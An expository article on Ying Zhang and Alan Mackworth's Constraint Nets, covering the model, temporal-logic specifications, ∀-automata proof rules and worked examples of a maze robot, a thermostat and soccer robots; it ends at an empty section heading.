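# Constraint Nets: Ying Zhang and Alan Mackworth's method for modelling robots and proving what they will do

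## The problem and the Constraint Net model

Constraint Nets are a mathematical model of robots and their surroundings. Ying Zhang and Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, both computer scientists, developed the model from 1992 onwards, along with a separate language for stating what a robot must do and a method for proving that the modelled robot does it. A Constraint Net is a graph of variables and the operations linking them. The graph represents equations that describe how quantities such as a robot's position, motor commands and sensor readings change over time.

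In the technical report *Will the Robot Do the Right Thing?*, Zhang and Mackworth (1992) asked what the right thing is and how one can guarantee that the robot will do it. In their method, the designer models the robot together with its environment, specifies the desired behaviour, and proves that the model meets the specification. The proof applies to the physical robot only to the extent that the model fits it. Zhang (1994) acknowledged this limit with the line "A system that can be modeled is not the system itself," adapted from the Tao Te Ching, in *A Foundation for the Design and Analysis of Robotic Systems and Behaviors*.

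That work was Zhang's doctoral thesis, which Mackworth supervised. Zhang later moved to the Palo Alto Research Center. Mackworth's subject is constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet a set of conditions, as the digits in a solved sudoku do. *Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution* (Mackworth, 2009) calls it "central to intelligent behavior". The name "Constraint Nets" comes from this background, but the nets differ from the "constraint networks" that researchers use for static puzzles, because each equation in a Constraint Net restricts the whole history of a variable rather than a single value. *Constraint nets* (Zhang and Mackworth, 1995) is the journal account of the model, published in volume 138 of *Theoretical Computer Science* in February 1995. The MaRDI portal, an online mathematics catalogue, wrongly dates it to 1997.

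### Why one model for a whole robot

A typical planning program in artificial intelligence takes a description of the start and the goal, computes an answer once, and stops. A controller, such as the cruise control in a car, takes in a stream of readings and puts out a stream of commands for as long as the machine runs. Zhang and Mackworth called the planner's computation off-line and the controller's on-line, and they saw a basic mismatch between the two. Robots need both, but Zhang and Mackworth considered most attempts to combine them ad hoc, with no well-defined interface between the two levels.

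Suppose a robot plans a path to a door and sends the path to its motor controller, and then somebody moves a chair. Whether the robot still reaches the door depends on the planner, the controller and the chair together. Theories of planning and control each cover only one of these, so neither is enough to predict whether the robot will get there. Mackworth compared off-line planning to dead reckoning, in which a navigator follows a precomputed course without checking it against the surroundings. Both assume perfect knowledge of every action's effects.

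The mathematics available at the time had the same split. Differential equations describe motors and moving bodies but not programs that jump from one state to another, while automata and formal models of communicating programs describe only the jumps. Several groups were trying to cover both by adding clocks or delays to the models of programs. In *Constraint Nets*, Zhang and Mackworth (1992) instead started from the theory of dynamic systems, which already includes time, and generalised it to cover programs as well.

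Other researchers were also working on hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with discrete steps. In one popular approach, the hybrid automaton, each discrete state has its own differential equations. Zhang objected that a description in terms of global states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with two states each, for example, have 1,024 combined states. A net doesn't need to list these combined states because it describes each component separately and then connects them. However, some features that are built into other formalisms, such as time-outs and the order of steps in a program, have to be wired explicitly in a net.

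### Traces and transductions

The basic object in the theory is the trace, which is the values of one variable over the whole of time. The position of a car from the moment someone switches it on is a trace, and so is the on-off history of a touch sensor. Time may be continuous or discrete. Zhang defines it as little more than an ordered set of moments with a first moment and a way to measure the distance between any two.

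A transduction turns input traces into an output trace, and its output at any time depends only on inputs up to that time. If two inputs agree up to time t, their outputs must agree at t. Causes therefore cannot come after their effects. Zhang pointed out that an ideal frequency filter is not a transduction, since its output at one moment may depend on the entire input, including future values.

Nets use a small stock of transductions:

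- A transliteration applies an ordinary function at each moment and has no memory. Its output at time t is f(v(t)), where v is the input trace. Taking the cosine of a changing angle is a transliteration.
- A unit delay puts out a fixed starting value at time 0 and, at every later step, the input from the step before. It is the simplest form of memory.
- An integrator adds up its input over time from a starting value, so that it turns a speed into a distance. Zhang builds it out of tiny steps: over a short interval ε the output grows by ε times the input, and then ε shrinks to zero. For the equation s′ = −s this construction yields the correct exponential decay, s₀e⁻ᵗ.
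- An event-driven transduction has an extra input, called its clock, which carries a trace of 0s and 1s. Every switch from 0 to 1 or back counts as an event. The transduction acts only at events and holds its output steady in between.

The event-driven transduction lets a program and a physical body share one model. A steering program can wait until the front sensor switches on instead of running at every instant. It then makes a decision and holds it while the car turns, however long the turn takes.

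### Nets and what they mean

Formally, a Constraint Net is a triple ⟨Lc, Td, Cn⟩. Lc is a finite set of locations, which are the variables. Td is a finite set of transductions, each with one output port and some number of input ports. Cn is a set of connections between locations and ports that carry the same type of data. In a drawing the locations are circles, the transductions are boxes and the connections are arrows. Zhang and Mackworth imposed three rules:

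1. At most one connection points to each location.
2. Each port connects to exactly one location.
3. No location stands alone.

The first rule matters most because it stops two operations from setting the same variable. A location with no arrow pointing to it is an input. A net is open if it has any inputs and closed if it has none.

Every location that is not an input gives one equation, with the location on the left and its transduction on the right. The meaning of the net is a solution to all the equations at once, and that solution is a set of entire traces. Equations can have no solution or more than one, so a model used for proofs must define which solution counts. In Zhang's numerical examples, x = x − 2 has no solution, x = 0.5x − 2 has one (−4), and x = x² − 2 has two (−1 and 2).

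The remedy comes from the theory of programming languages. It adds an extra value, "undefined", which ranks below all the ordinary values because it carries no information. At first, every non-input location is undefined at every moment. The equations are then applied repeatedly, and each pass may fill in missing values but never changes those already filled in. The passes build up to the least solution, which contains only what the equations force. A standard theorem guarantees that this solution exists if the transductions are continuous in a technical sense, which implies that adding information to the input never reduces the information in the output.

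The constant trace x = 4 satisfies the equation x = 0.5x + 2. But the least solution is undefined, because half of "undefined" plus 2 is still undefined, so every pass gives undefined again. If the loop contains a unit delay with starting value 0, each new x is half the previous x plus 2, and the values are 0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4. Engineers call the undelayed version an algebraic loop, in which a quantity depends on itself at the same instant. Zhang counts it as undefined because it would require infinite computation in zero time.

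This convention is sensible, but it can hide the fact that an equation has more than one solution. The differential equation x′ = 2√x with x(0) = 0 has infinitely many solutions, including x = 0 and x = t², but the net yields only x = 0. If a designer's physical equations have the same problem, the net will still give a single answer, but the physical system is not guaranteed to behave that way.

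### A car as a net

Zhang's running example was a radio-controlled car from the laboratory's robot soccer project. It drives forwards and backwards and steers with its front wheels, but it cannot move sideways. The equations are:

x′ = v cos θ  
y′ = v sin θ  
θ′ = v/R, where R = L/tan α

Here (x, y) is the position of the car's tail, θ is the car's heading, v is its speed, α is the angle of its front wheels and L is its length. A prime marks a rate of change. R is the turning radius, the distance from the tail to the centre of the circle the car is driving on.

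To turn the equations into a net, Zhang replaced v/R with the equivalent v × tan α × (1/L), which also works when the wheels point straight ahead and R would be infinite. The symbols then fall into the following groups.

| Symbol | Part in the net |
|---|---|
| v, α | input locations |
| x, y, θ | output locations |
| x′, y′, θ′ | output locations that feed the integrators |
| cos, sin, tan, multiplication | transliterations |
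| ∫ (one each for x, y and θ) | integrators |
| L | a fixed number, not a location |

The net takes the tangent of the steering angle and multiplies it by v and 1/L to get θ′. An integrator turns θ′ into the heading θ. The net then multiplies the cosine and sine of θ by v to get x′ and y′, and two more integrators turn these into the position.

Suppose the car is 20 cm long and its wheels are turned to 45 degrees. The tangent of 45 degrees is 1, so the turning radius R is 20/1 = 20 cm, the same as the car's length. At 10 cm per second, the heading changes by 10/20 = 0.5 radians per second, and the car completes a circle in about 12.6 seconds. With the wheels at 30 degrees, the tangent is about 0.577 and the radius grows to about 35 cm.

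This simple model lets the controller set speed and steering angle directly and has no terms for wheel slip or motor delay. Zhang noted that v and α count as control inputs only "for now". A more detailed model could include the motor and steering gear as additional nets, since any net can be a module in a larger one.

### Body, controller and environment

The car's net is open, because something has to supply v and α. In the full model three modules supply one another:

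X = BODY(U, Y)  
U = CONTROLLER(X, Y)  
Y = ENVIRONMENT(X)

X stands for the traces of the body's state, U for the commands and Y for the state of the environment. The body is the part of the robot that the controller acts on directly; the early papers call it the "plant". For the soccer car, X is position and heading, U is speed and steering angle, and Y might be the position of the ball. The robot's behaviour is the joint solution of all three equations, so a designer cannot establish what a robot will do by studying its program alone.

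The three equations form a loop, which can leave a net undefined. This one does not, because integrators produce the car's position and heading. These depend on the commands the car has already received, not on the current one, so the passes that build the least solution have values to start from.

A closed net gives a single history, but most environments are too uncertain to model that way. Zhang handled this uncertainty with hidden inputs, which are locations whose values the modeller leaves free. The module then represents a set of possible histories, one for each way the hidden inputs might behave, and a proof has to cover all of them. Zhang and Mackworth also observed that the controller's net can run as the controller of the real robot, which removes one possible mismatch between the model and the robot. The designer still has to model the physics of the body and the environment correctly.

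Designers can build nets on screen with ALERT or the later CNJ (Constraint Nets in Java). For ALERT, Zhang added the event-driven transductions that the commercial package Simulink lacked.

### Saying what the robot should do

The net describes how each part behaves from moment to moment. A requirement such as "the car gets the ball to the target" concerns the whole history, without specifying how the car does it. One usually can't tell directly from the net whether such a requirement will be met. As Zhang and Mackworth noted, most nonlinear systems have no closed-form solution, and a simulation covers only the runs someone has tried.

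They therefore kept two languages, one for the system and one for the requirements. Other researchers used a single language for both. In their 2003 overview, *A Formal Approach to Agent Design*, Mackworth and Zhang granted that this has an advantage, since the same formal approach then serves for both building a system and checking it. But they objected that a language powerful enough for both jobs usually makes building or checking hard. Another reason to keep the languages separate is that a requirement that merely restates the design will be true of the design whatever its faults.

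The requirements language is a temporal logic, a logic with operators for time. It needs two symbols here. □P means that P is always true from now on, and ◇P means that P is eventually true, at some moment or other. Combinations of the two cover the commonest requirements:

- Safety, □¬P: the bad situation P never occurs. The car never comes closer to a wall than some set limit.
- Goal achievement, ◇□P: eventually P becomes true and stays true. The ball reaches the target and remains there.
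- Persistence, □◇P: P becomes true again and again, without end. A robot that has to cross a maze from west to east keeps on making moves to the east.

The order of □ and ◇ matters. If the 20 cm car circles with its wheels at 45 degrees, it points east once every 12.6 seconds for as long as it runs. It therefore satisfies □◇(the car points east), but it fails ◇□(the car points east) because it never settles on that heading. It also satisfies the safety requirement that its tail stay within 40 cm of where it began.

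Zhang also added deadlines, so that a formula can require a response to every event within a time τ. But Zhang had no general procedure for checking whether a net satisfies a formula. For the proofs, Zhang and Mackworth used ∀-automata, which are finite diagrams of states that express such requirements and come with rules for proving that a net meets them.

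## The maze robot: proving that a controller never stays stuck

In *Will the Robot Do the Right Thing?*, Zhang and Mackworth gave a complete proof for a robot that has to cross a maze from west to east. The maze is an endless plane with separate T-shaped obstacles, each of which has a limited size and may point in any of the four compass directions. The robot moves on a grid, one square per step. It could get stuck behind an obstacle, so the proof has to show that it always gets past.

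### Two sensors, three motors and one bit of memory

The drawing of the robot has touch sensors and motors on all four sides, but the controller uses only some of them. It reads the east sensor SE and the north sensor SN, each of which is 1 when the robot touches a wall directly on that side. It commands the east, north and south motors: ME, MN and MS. It also has one bit of memory, FF, named after the flip-flop circuit that stores it. The motor commands are:

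ME = ¬SE  
MN = ¬(FF ∨ SN) ∧ SE  
MS = FF ∧ SE

The symbols ¬, ∨ and ∧ mean "not", "or" and "and". The first equation means that the robot moves east whenever no wall blocks its way. The other two apply only when there is a wall to the east. The robot then goes north if FF is 0 and the way north is clear, and it goes south if FF is 1.

FF becomes 1 when the robot touches a wall to the north and resets to 0 when the way east is clear. If both happen at once, FF becomes 1, and if neither happens, it keeps its value.

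The robot needs this memory because of obstacles such as a wall with its stem pointing west. Suppose the robot is against the wall, just below the stem. It can't go north, so it goes south one square, where nothing touches its north side. A controller without memory would then send it north again, and the robot would move back and forth between the two squares for ever. With FF at 1, the robot keeps going south until it has cleared the wall.

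The robot's body has equations too:

X′ = X + ME  
Y′ = Y + MN − MS

Here a prime marks the value at the next step, not a rate of change. X is the number of squares to the east, and Y is the number of squares to the north. In these equations, the body always moves when the controller commands it to.

### The requirement as an automaton

The requirement is □◇ME, which means that the robot moves east infinitely often. This is enough to get the robot across the maze because the controller has no command for moving west. X never falls, and each eastward move adds 1 to it, so the robot eventually passes any given column. Zhang wrote in the thesis that □◇ME ensures escape from any finite maze "for the given design and environment". That qualification is needed because a robot that could also drive west might satisfy □◇ME by going back and forth in the same place.

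To prove the requirement, Zhang and Mackworth turned it into a ∀-automaton. The computer scientists Manna and Pnueli introduced these automata in 1987 to check concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. The full version of their paper is *Specification and verification of concurrent programs by ∀-automata* (1989).

A ∀-automaton is a finite diagram of states that follows the system step by step. Each state has an entry condition, which says when the automaton may start there. Each arrow has a condition under which the automaton may move along it. A run is a sequence of states that obeys these conditions. The designer marks some states as recurrent and some as stable, and any state with neither mark is bad. A run is acceptable in either of two cases:

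- It visits at least one recurrent state infinitely often.
- From some point on, it visits only stable states.

The conditions may allow several runs over the same trace. A conventional automaton accepts the trace if at least one run is acceptable, whereas a ∀-automaton (∀ means "for all") accepts it only if every run is. This definition suits proofs because it is enough to show that no run can fail, without searching for a successful one.

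The automaton for the maze robot has two states, which we can call "moving" (when ME is 1) and "blocked" (when ME is 0). "Moving" is recurrent and "blocked" is bad, so a run fails only if the robot stops moving east and never starts again. If the designer marked "moving" as stable instead of recurrent, the same diagram would express ◇□ME, which means that the robot eventually moves east without further interruption. This isn't guaranteed for the maze robot, because there may always be another obstacle ahead.

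Simple requirements like these are just as easy to write in temporal logic. But Manna and Pnueli showed that ∀-automata have the same expressive power as an extended temporal logic, which can express some requirements that the basic logic can't, such as that P holds at every second step.

### The proof rules

A trace never ends, so nobody can check one by following it all the way. Zhang and Mackworth adapted Manna and Pnueli's rules for programs to Constraint Nets. The rules work in two phases and reduce a claim about endless traces to claims about single steps.

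The first phase attaches an invariant to each automaton state. This is a statement about the system that must be true whenever the automaton is in that state. Two conditions guarantee it:

- Initiality: if the automaton can start in a state, that state's invariant is true at the start.
- Consecution: if the current state's invariant is true, the net takes one step and the automaton moves to a new state, then the new state's invariant is true.

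The second phase attaches a ranking function to each automaton state. The function assigns a rank to every situation the system can be in. The ranks must come from a set in which no sequence can fall for ever, such as the natural numbers. Three conditions apply:

- Definedness: every situation that satisfies the invariant has a rank.
- Non-increase: a step into a stable state never raises the rank.
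- Decrease: every step into a bad state lowers the rank.

A step into a recurrent state may change the rank in any way.

To see why this works, suppose that some run failed. After some point it would never visit a recurrent state again. It would keep visiting bad states, though, because a run that eventually stays in stable states passes. From that point on, each visit to a bad state would lower the rank and nothing would raise it, so the rank would have to fall infinitely many times, which is impossible.

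The rules are also complete, meaning that if a net satisfies its automaton, suitable invariants and ranking functions exist. In the thesis, Zhang showed how to define a rank in such cases by counting the bad states on each path the system could still take without reaching a recurrent state, and using the largest count. A designer still has to find a usable formula for the rank, and for the maze robot this is the only part of the proof that takes ingenuity.

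### A rank for a blocked robot

The invariants are that ME is 1 in "moving" and 0 in "blocked". They are trivial here because the automaton's own conditions require them.

For the ranking function, let L be the maximum length of an obstacle. Let DN and DS be the Y-coordinates of the north and south ends of the obstacle that the robot is touching. The rank is a pair of numbers:

| Situation | Rank |
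|---|---|
| No wall to the east | ⟨1, 1 + L⟩ |
| Wall to the east, FF = 0 | ⟨1, DN − Y⟩ |
| Wall to the east, FF = 1 | ⟨0, Y − DS⟩ |

Pairs are ordered by their first number, then by their second when the first numbers are equal, so any pair that starts with 0 is lower than any pair that starts with 1. The first number shows whether the robot may still have to turn round. The second is the distance to whichever end of the obstacle the robot is heading for.

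A robot can enter or remain in "blocked" in four ways, and the rank falls in each of them:

1. The robot was moving east and has just met a wall. Its rank was ⟨1, 1 + L⟩. The second number is now at most L, so the rank has fallen whatever FF is.
2. The robot is blocked, FF is 0 and the way north is clear. It moves one square north, and DN − Y falls by 1.
3. The robot is blocked, FF is 0 and there is a wall to the north. All three motors are off for one step while FF changes to 1. The first number falls from 1 to 0, so the rank falls even if the second number rises.
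4. The robot is blocked and FF is 1. It moves one square south, and Y − DS falls by 1.

FF can't go back to 0 while the robot is blocked, because only a clear way east resets it. The robot therefore turns round at most once per obstacle.

Zhang and Mackworth didn't trace the ranks for a particular obstacle, but the equations make this easy. In this example, a wall is on rows 0 to 4, with its stem pointing west at row 2. The robot arrives from the west on row 0, with FF at 0.

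| Step | Row | SE | SN | FF | What the robot does | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | moves north | ⟨1, 4⟩ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | waits | ⟨1, 3⟩ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | moves south | ⟨0, 1⟩ |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | moves south | ⟨0, 0⟩ |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | moves east | ⟨1, 1 + L⟩ |

At step 1 the stem is directly north, so the robot stops for one step while FF changes. At step 4 it has passed the south end of the wall and is free. The rank goes back up, which the rules allow because "moving" is a recurrent state. It has to rise so that it can fall again when the robot meets the next obstacle.

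□◇ME sets no deadline, so a robot that took a million steps to get round each obstacle would still satisfy it. Zhang and Mackworth therefore added a timed requirement: a blocked robot moves east again within 2L steps. Proving this requires another function, which counts down the remaining time, and they didn't give one for the maze robot. But the equations suggest that the bound is right. The slowest case is when the robot meets the bottom of an upright T's stem. If the T is L squares high, the robot climbs L − 2 squares to the crossbar, waits one step and goes down L − 1 squares, a total of 2L − 2 steps.

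### What the proof assumes about the obstacles

The proof uses equations for FF and for the robot's body, but none for the maze. The obstacles enter the proof only through L, DN and DS, and through the assumption that a robot heading for the end of an obstacle can get there. The controller helps make that assumption hold. It never sends the robot east or north into a wall, because it checks the sensor on that side first, but it has no such check for the south.

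For T-shaped obstacles this does no harm. When the robot turns south it has just touched a stem or a crossbar to its north, and a T has nothing further south to stop it. A U-shaped pocket open to the west can trap the robot. Zhang and Mackworth did not discuss this case, but it follows from their equations. Suppose the pocket has arms on rows 0 and 4, joined by a wall on the east side, and the robot enters along row 2. It meets the wall, goes north to row 3, touches the upper arm and turns south. On row 1 it runs into the lower arm. The wall is still to its east, so SE stays at 1. FF also stays at 1, and the command is still to go south. The robot pushes against the lower arm for ever and never moves east again.

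The ranks in the pocket are ⟨1, 2⟩, ⟨1, 1⟩, ⟨0, 3⟩, ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨0, 1⟩. A real robot would stay at ⟨0, 1⟩, which violates the decrease condition. This failure doesn't appear in the model because the body equation subtracts 1 from Y whenever MS is 1, even if something is in the way, so the modelled robot passes through the lower arm and escapes. If the body equation allowed for walls, Y would stop changing and the proof would fail at that step. Reading a south sensor would not get the robot out, because the only exit from the pocket is to the west and the controller has no command to move west.

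None of this makes the theorem false, because Zhang and Mackworth restricted the maze to T-shaped obstacles, which excludes the U. But two Ts can form a similar trap if they are close enough together. A robot approaching the same wall, on rows 0 to 4, along row 3, just above the stem, would normally arrive with FF at 0, go north and get past. But if part of another obstacle is on row 4, with a single free column between it and the wall, the robot's north sensor sets FF to 1 as the robot passes underneath. One step later the robot reaches the wall with FF still at 1, turns south and pushes against the stem for ever. A second free column would give FF time to reset. Zhang and Mackworth called the obstacles "separated" without giving a minimum gap, so a user of the theorem has to work out how much separation it needs.

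Zhang's thesis describes a later maze robot that can get out of pockets. It is a wall-following car with touch sensors at the front and on the right. When it meets a wall, it turns left and drives along with the wall on its right. When that wall ends, it turns right, unless it is already facing east, in which case it drives on. In the U-shaped pocket, these rules take it north along the inner wall, west along the upper arm, round the tip and east again over the top. The heading includes full turns, so a car that has turned through 360 degrees doesn't yet count as facing east.

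Zhang assumed that this car doesn't start inside a closed block and always has enough room to turn. According to the thesis, the error in the car's heading must also stay below l/M radians, where l is the car's length and M is the maximum obstacle size, or the car may drift into the wall it is following. For a 20 cm car and obstacles up to 2 metres across, the limit is a tenth of a radian, or a little under 6 degrees. Zhang admitted that such solutions "seem ad hoc" but expected similar choices to come up in the design of every hybrid system.

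### A proof that needs only invariants

Zhang and Mackworth's other example is a robot that puts caps on jars. The left hand picks up a jar and holds it while the right hand fits the cap. Each hand works at its own speed and may have to wait for supplies, so a coordinator grants permission to each in turn. Each request or grant is a switch of a signal from 0 to 1 or back. C1 carries the grants to the left hand and C2 the grants to the right, and both start at 0. The grants must alternate, beginning with the left hand. The automaton for this requirement has one state for "no jar waiting", with the invariant C1 = C2, and another for "jar waiting", with the invariant C1 ≠ C2. Both are recurrent. The third state, for errors, has the invariant "false", so the proof must show that the system can never enter it. In the circuit, C2 can only keep its value or copy C1, so it can't switch while the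 two are equal. C1 can only keep its value or take the opposite of C2's, so it can't switch while they differ. The error state is the only bad state, and because the system can't reach it, the proof needs no ranking function. The requirement is weak, since even a coordinator that never granted anything would satisfy it. It also covers only the order of the grants, not whether the hands requested them. If both hands' request signals started at 0, the right hand would get its first permission without requesting it, and the proof of alternation would still hold. In her thesis, Zhang used much the same circuit to coordinate a producer and a consumer, and avoided this problem by starting the producer's request signal at 0 and the consumer's at 1.

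## The thermostat and the soccer robot: controllers that solve constraints over time

The maze robot's controller came first and the proof afterwards. A designer can also start from the requirement, by stating it as a constraint and building the controller to solve it. A sudoku solver fills in a fixed grid and stops. A thermostat's constraint is that room temperature equals target temperature, but it can't compute an answer and stop, because the room keeps losing heat. Mackworth and Zhang therefore treated constraint satisfaction as a process in time. The solution is a trace, and the controller solves the constraint if the trace approaches the values that satisfy it.

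Mackworth illustrated this with a humanoid robot kicking a ball. If we plot the ball's position on one axis and the foot's position on the other, each moment is a point and the constraint "foot position equals ball position" is a diagonal line. The controller solves the constraint if the system's path always leads to that line and either stays there or keeps coming back soon enough. Mathematicians call such a line an attractor. The path also depends on the leg motors, the ball and how wet the field is, so a controller that solves the constraint on a dry field may fail on a wet one.

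Exact equality is usually too much to ask, so the definition allows a tolerance ε. In the thermostat's case, the room temperature T has to come within ε of the target. Mackworth and Zhang gave a strong and a weak version of this requirement:

- ◇□(|T − target| < ε): the temperature eventually enters the band around the target and stays there.
- □◇(|T − target| < ε): the temperature may leave the band, but it always returns.

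### A thermostat in numbers

The thermostat is the controller, the furnace is the body and the room is the environment. The furnace turns on when the room is more than C degrees below the target and off when the room is more than C degrees above it. Between those limits, the furnace stays on or off as it was. The room warms at a constant rate k when the furnace is on and cools at a constant rate m when it is off. Mackworth and Zhang stated that the strong requirement needs C < ε, but they gave no numbers, so the figures below are invented for illustration.

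Suppose the target is 20 degrees and the room starts at 12. The room warms by 0.5 degrees a minute and cools by 0.25, and ε is 1, so the band runs from 19 to 21. With C = 0.5, the room enters the band after 7/0.5 = 14 minutes. The furnace then goes off at 20.5 and on again at 19.5, and the temperature moves between those two values forever, so the strong requirement holds.

With C = 1.5, the temperature rises to 21.5 before the furnace turns off and falls to 18.5 before it turns on again, so it repeatedly leaves the band and only the weak requirement holds. A designer might still prefer this setting, because the furnace starts once every 18 minutes instead of once every 6.

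Suppose C is 0.5 again but the furnace responds two minutes late. At 20.5 the thermostat gives the command to switch off, but the temperature rises another degree, to a peak of 21.5.

| Case | Temperature range after warming up | Length of a cycle | Time outside the band per cycle | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.5, no lag | 19.5 to 20.5 | 6 minutes | none | ◇□ and □◇ |
| C = 1.5, no lag | 18.5 to 21.5 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | □◇ only |
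| C = 0.5, two-minute lag | 19 to 21.5 | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | □◇ only |

The condition C < ε is therefore correct for a furnace that responds at once, but not for one that responds after a lag. The lag adds k times its length to the overshoot, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1 degree here. That equals the whole tolerance, so no positive C works. The owner would need a faster switch, a weaker furnace or a wider tolerance.

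Zhang analysed this problem for a smoother controller, which pushes an error back to zero at a rate of k times the error. If the controller acts on a reading that is δ minutes old, the error can fade without oscillating only if kδ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. A long enough lag can make a stable system unstable. Infrequent readings have a similar effect. If the controller reads the error every δ minutes and keeps its response constant between readings, each reading is 1 − kδ times the one before. With kδ = 3, an error of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8.

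Mackworth and Zhang wrote that a thermostat meeting the strong requirement returns to the band "no matter how disturbed". In their model this is true of a single disturbance, such as someone opening and closing a door. But if a window stays open and the room loses heat faster than the furnace can supply it, k is no longer positive and neither requirement holds.

### Adding deadlines

The strong requirement would allow the room to take a year to warm up. To set deadlines, Zhang extended the ∀-automata used for the maze robot to continuous time and added two kinds of limit. The result is a timed ∀-automaton:

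- A local limit applies to one state. It caps the length of every unbroken stay in that state.
- A global limit applies to the bad states together. It caps the total time the automaton spends in them over any period in which it visits no recurrent state.

A timed ∀-automaton accepts a trace only if every run is acceptable and keeps within the limits.

For the thermostat, let "outside the band" be a bad state and "inside the band" a stable one. When C is 1.5, the room takes 14 minutes to warm up, and after that it is never outside the band for more than 3 minutes at a time. A local limit of 14 minutes on "outside" therefore holds, but no global limit does, because the total time outside grows by 6 minutes every cycle. If the designer instead marks "inside" as recurrent, which expresses the weak requirement, the global count restarts each time the room returns to the band, so a global limit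 of 14 minutes is enough.

In continuous time, a trace could in principle cross the edge of the band infinitely often within one minute, and the automaton would then have no run over it. Since the definition requires only that every run be acceptable, such a trace would pass automatically. Zhang's theorem that the proof rules are sound therefore assumes that every trace of the system has a run.

Timed ∀-automata can express requirements such as "the robot responds to each signal within 5 time units" or "the learning algorithm's error falls below the tolerance by time t". They can't express "use as little energy as possible", because that compares a trace with all the alternatives. They also leave out probability, although Mackworth and Zhang suggested requiring only a given percentage of runs to be acceptable. In *Constraint-Based Agents*, Mackworth and Zhang also proposed using requirements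 to compare robots with different designs. If robot B meets every listed requirement that robot A meets, B is at least as good as A by that list.

### Proving that the room warms up in time

Proofs about continuous change use a Lyapunov function in place of the maze robot's ranking function. It measures distance from the goal and decreases over time. Zhang's rules for it match those for ranks, except that in a bad state it must fall at least as fast as some fixed rate. Otherwise, it could fall forever without the system reaching its goal. For example, a room that was 1.5 degrees from the target, then 1.25, then 1.125 and so on would keep getting closer to the band but never enter it.

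The obvious choice for the thermostat is |T − 20|, the distance from the target. It doesn't work, because it rises and falls inside the band, and the rules forbid any rise in a stable state. The distance to the band does work:

V = |T − 20| − 1 outside the band, and V = 0 inside it.

With C = 0.5 and no lag, the furnace is always on below 19 degrees and always off above 21. V therefore falls by at least 0.25 a minute outside the band, the slower of the two rates. V starts at 8 − 1 = 7, so the room can be outside the band for at most 7/0.25 = 28 minutes in total.

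The room takes only 14 minutes, because it starts cold and warms faster than it cools. A room that started at 28 degrees would take the full 28 minutes. The proof covers both cases with one calculation, using the invariant that the temperature is never more than 8 degrees from the target. Zhang's rules also require a timing function, which must fall by at least one minute for every minute spent in a bad state. Dividing V by 0.25 gives such a function.

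The same V shows why the other two thermostats fail. With C = 1.5, the furnace is still on when the room reaches 21 degrees, so V rises from 0 to 0.5 as the room leaves the band. The same happens with the two-minute lag. No other choice of V could make the proof work, because these systems violate the strong requirement.

### What a computer can prove by itself

If time is discrete and every variable has a finite number of possible values, a computer can do the whole proof. Zhang's algorithm first lists all the combinations of system state and automaton state that the system can reach, so the designer doesn't need to find invariants. It then searches for loops that pass through a bad state without visiting a recurrent one. If it finds one, the requirement fails, because the system could go round that loop for ever. Otherwise, the algorithm checks the time spent along each path against the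 limits.

The running time is polynomial in the number of combinations, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of components. To check a robot, the algorithm has to list its reachable combined states, even though a Constraint Net can describe the robot without listing them. Zhang reduced the problem somewhat by showing that the search can leave out some variables. For example, if a requirement concerns only the outputs of the unit delays, the search needs to follow only those outputs.

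When time is discrete but variables can take infinitely many values, the method is semi-automatic. A person supplies the invariants, Lyapunov functions and timing functions, and a theorem prover may be able to check that they satisfy the rules. A person generally has to find the functions for continuous and hybrid systems too. No algorithm can verify all Constraint Nets, because they can carry out any computation that a program can. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

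Zhang applied the automatic method to an elevator in a four-floor building. Moving one floor or serving one takes a single step. Zhang required the elevator to serve a passenger's request for the second floor within 7 time units, and a call to go up from somebody waiting on the second floor within 11. Both limits hold as long as nobody repeats a request just after the elevator has served it. Otherwise, a person who keeps pressing the button can hold the elevator at one floor forever. Zhang considered it more realistic to count only the time the elevator is moving, and a Prolog program verified that it serves a request for the second floor within 4 units of movement. Counting time this way requires a global limit, which Zhang's timed temporal logic can't express. Zhang also built a continuous model, with motor force and friction, but only simulated it.

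### From a constraint to a controller

Mackworth and Zhang argued that controllers designed as constraint solvers are easier to verify. A designer can sometimes derive the controller automatically from the requirement and a model of the body and environment. They cited a simple goal-scoring robot as a case where this had worked.

One general recipe is to express the constraint as an amount of error and then reduce the error. Zhang did this for a robot arm with two joints. If the hand is at (x, y) and should be at (x_d, y_d), the error is

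E = ½(x_d − x)² + ½(y_d − y)².

The controller works out how E changes with each joint angle and adjusts the angles in the direction that reduces E fastest. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. Zhang proved that it reaches a solution from any starting point if E is convex, or bowl-shaped. The arm's error isn't bowl-shaped as a function of the joint angles. Suppose the arm is fully stretched and the target is halfway along it. The hand can reach the target only if the elbow bends, but the first tiny bend moves the hand sideways rather than inwards, so the slope of E is zero and the controller does nothing. In practice a small disturbance would free the arm, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

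The arm's controller has two layers. The upper layer uses the gradient method to choose the joint angles, and the lower layer drives the hydraulic motors to reach them. Mackworth and Zhang extended this pattern to any number of layers. Each layer sends constraints to the layer below and reports to the layer above. Everything below a layer acts as a simpler body for that layer to control. The lower layers typically react continuously, while the upper ones plan in discrete steps.

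### Soccer by trial and error

Mackworth proposed robot soccer as a research challenge in 1992, after the laboratory had built its first players. A soccer robot has to plan ahead but also react at once when the ball or an opponent moves. The first two players, Zeno and Heraclitus, were toy radio-controlled trucks with coloured circles on top, and a camera above the field tracked them. Smaller model cars later played two against two on a ping-pong table with a squash ball, at up to a metre per second.

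These early controllers had a planner on top of a conventional feedback controller, and weren't Constraint Nets. Mackworth recalled the method as "try it and see". The system was very unstable whenever the students added new behaviours, and it was hard to debug and even harder to prove anything about.

Later players used the constraint-based approach. Yu Zhang and Mackworth built three-layer controllers as Constraint Nets for UBC Dynamo98, a complete team that played in a computer simulation. The "Y. Zhang" on the soccer-team papers of 1998 to 2002 is Yu Zhang, not Ying Zhang.

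### Four constraints in order of priority

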